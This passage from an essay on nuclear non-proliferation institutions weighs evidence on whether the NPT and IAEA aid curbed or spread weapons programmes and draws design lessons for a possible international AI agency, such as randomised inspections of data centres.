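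The treaty could have had an effect even if most of these explanations are right. It gave the superpowers a respectable way to put pressure on their allies, and they learned from inspections where to apply it. The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it might have achieved much less without the support of both superpowers.

### Whether sharing technology backfired

The IAEA promotes nuclear technology as well as inspecting it, so the regime may also have done some harm. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Canada agreed to provide the reactor in 1956, as development aid, before the IAEA existed, so the case is stronger evidence against careless sharing than against the agency.

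Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. In 2014 Gartzke and Kroenig introduced a collection of studies that included new data on the IAEA's own aid. In one of them, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries that received aid for producing and processing nuclear fuel were more likely to seek weapons.

Selection could explain some of this too, since a government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for help with nuclear fuel. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that civilian programmes rarely lead to weapons because they also make a government easier to watch and give it more to lose from sanctions. The kind of help probably matters, since a plant that separates plutonium gives a country much of what it needs for a bomb and a machine for treating cancer gives it very little.

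### What this suggests for design

Penalties have the best statistical support of any design feature. Poirier and Hoffman go further and argue that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a reason to be less categorical. It contains no penalties of its own, but governments and the Security Council have imposed sanctions on countries that broke it, which a researcher who read only the treaty's text would miss. Oversight on its own may have shown no benefit in the 2022 review because an inspector's report achieves little if nobody acts on it. States setting up an inspectorate could therefore agree beforehand on how they will respond to a violation.

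Agreements negotiated by a few countries seem to achieve more, but organisations with many members last longer. Starting small and adding members later might combine these advantages, although neither finding comes from testing that approach.

Gray's results on staff come from trade bodies and may not apply to other fields. They seem especially relevant to AI, though, because an AI agency would have to compete with very rich companies for the same specialists. It would need to pay them well, put its offices where they want to live, and let them publish findings that a member government dislikes.

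An agency could also produce better evidence of whether its inspections work. If it could inspect only 20 of 100 data centres in its first year, it could choose them at random, so that neither the owners nor their governments decided which were inspected first. Comparing security flaws at those 20 with flaws at the other 80 a year later would show whether the inspections had helped. This could reveal that inspections were useless before governments came to depend on them, but it wouldn't show whether the agency had prevented a catastrophe, because catastrophes would be too rare to measure.
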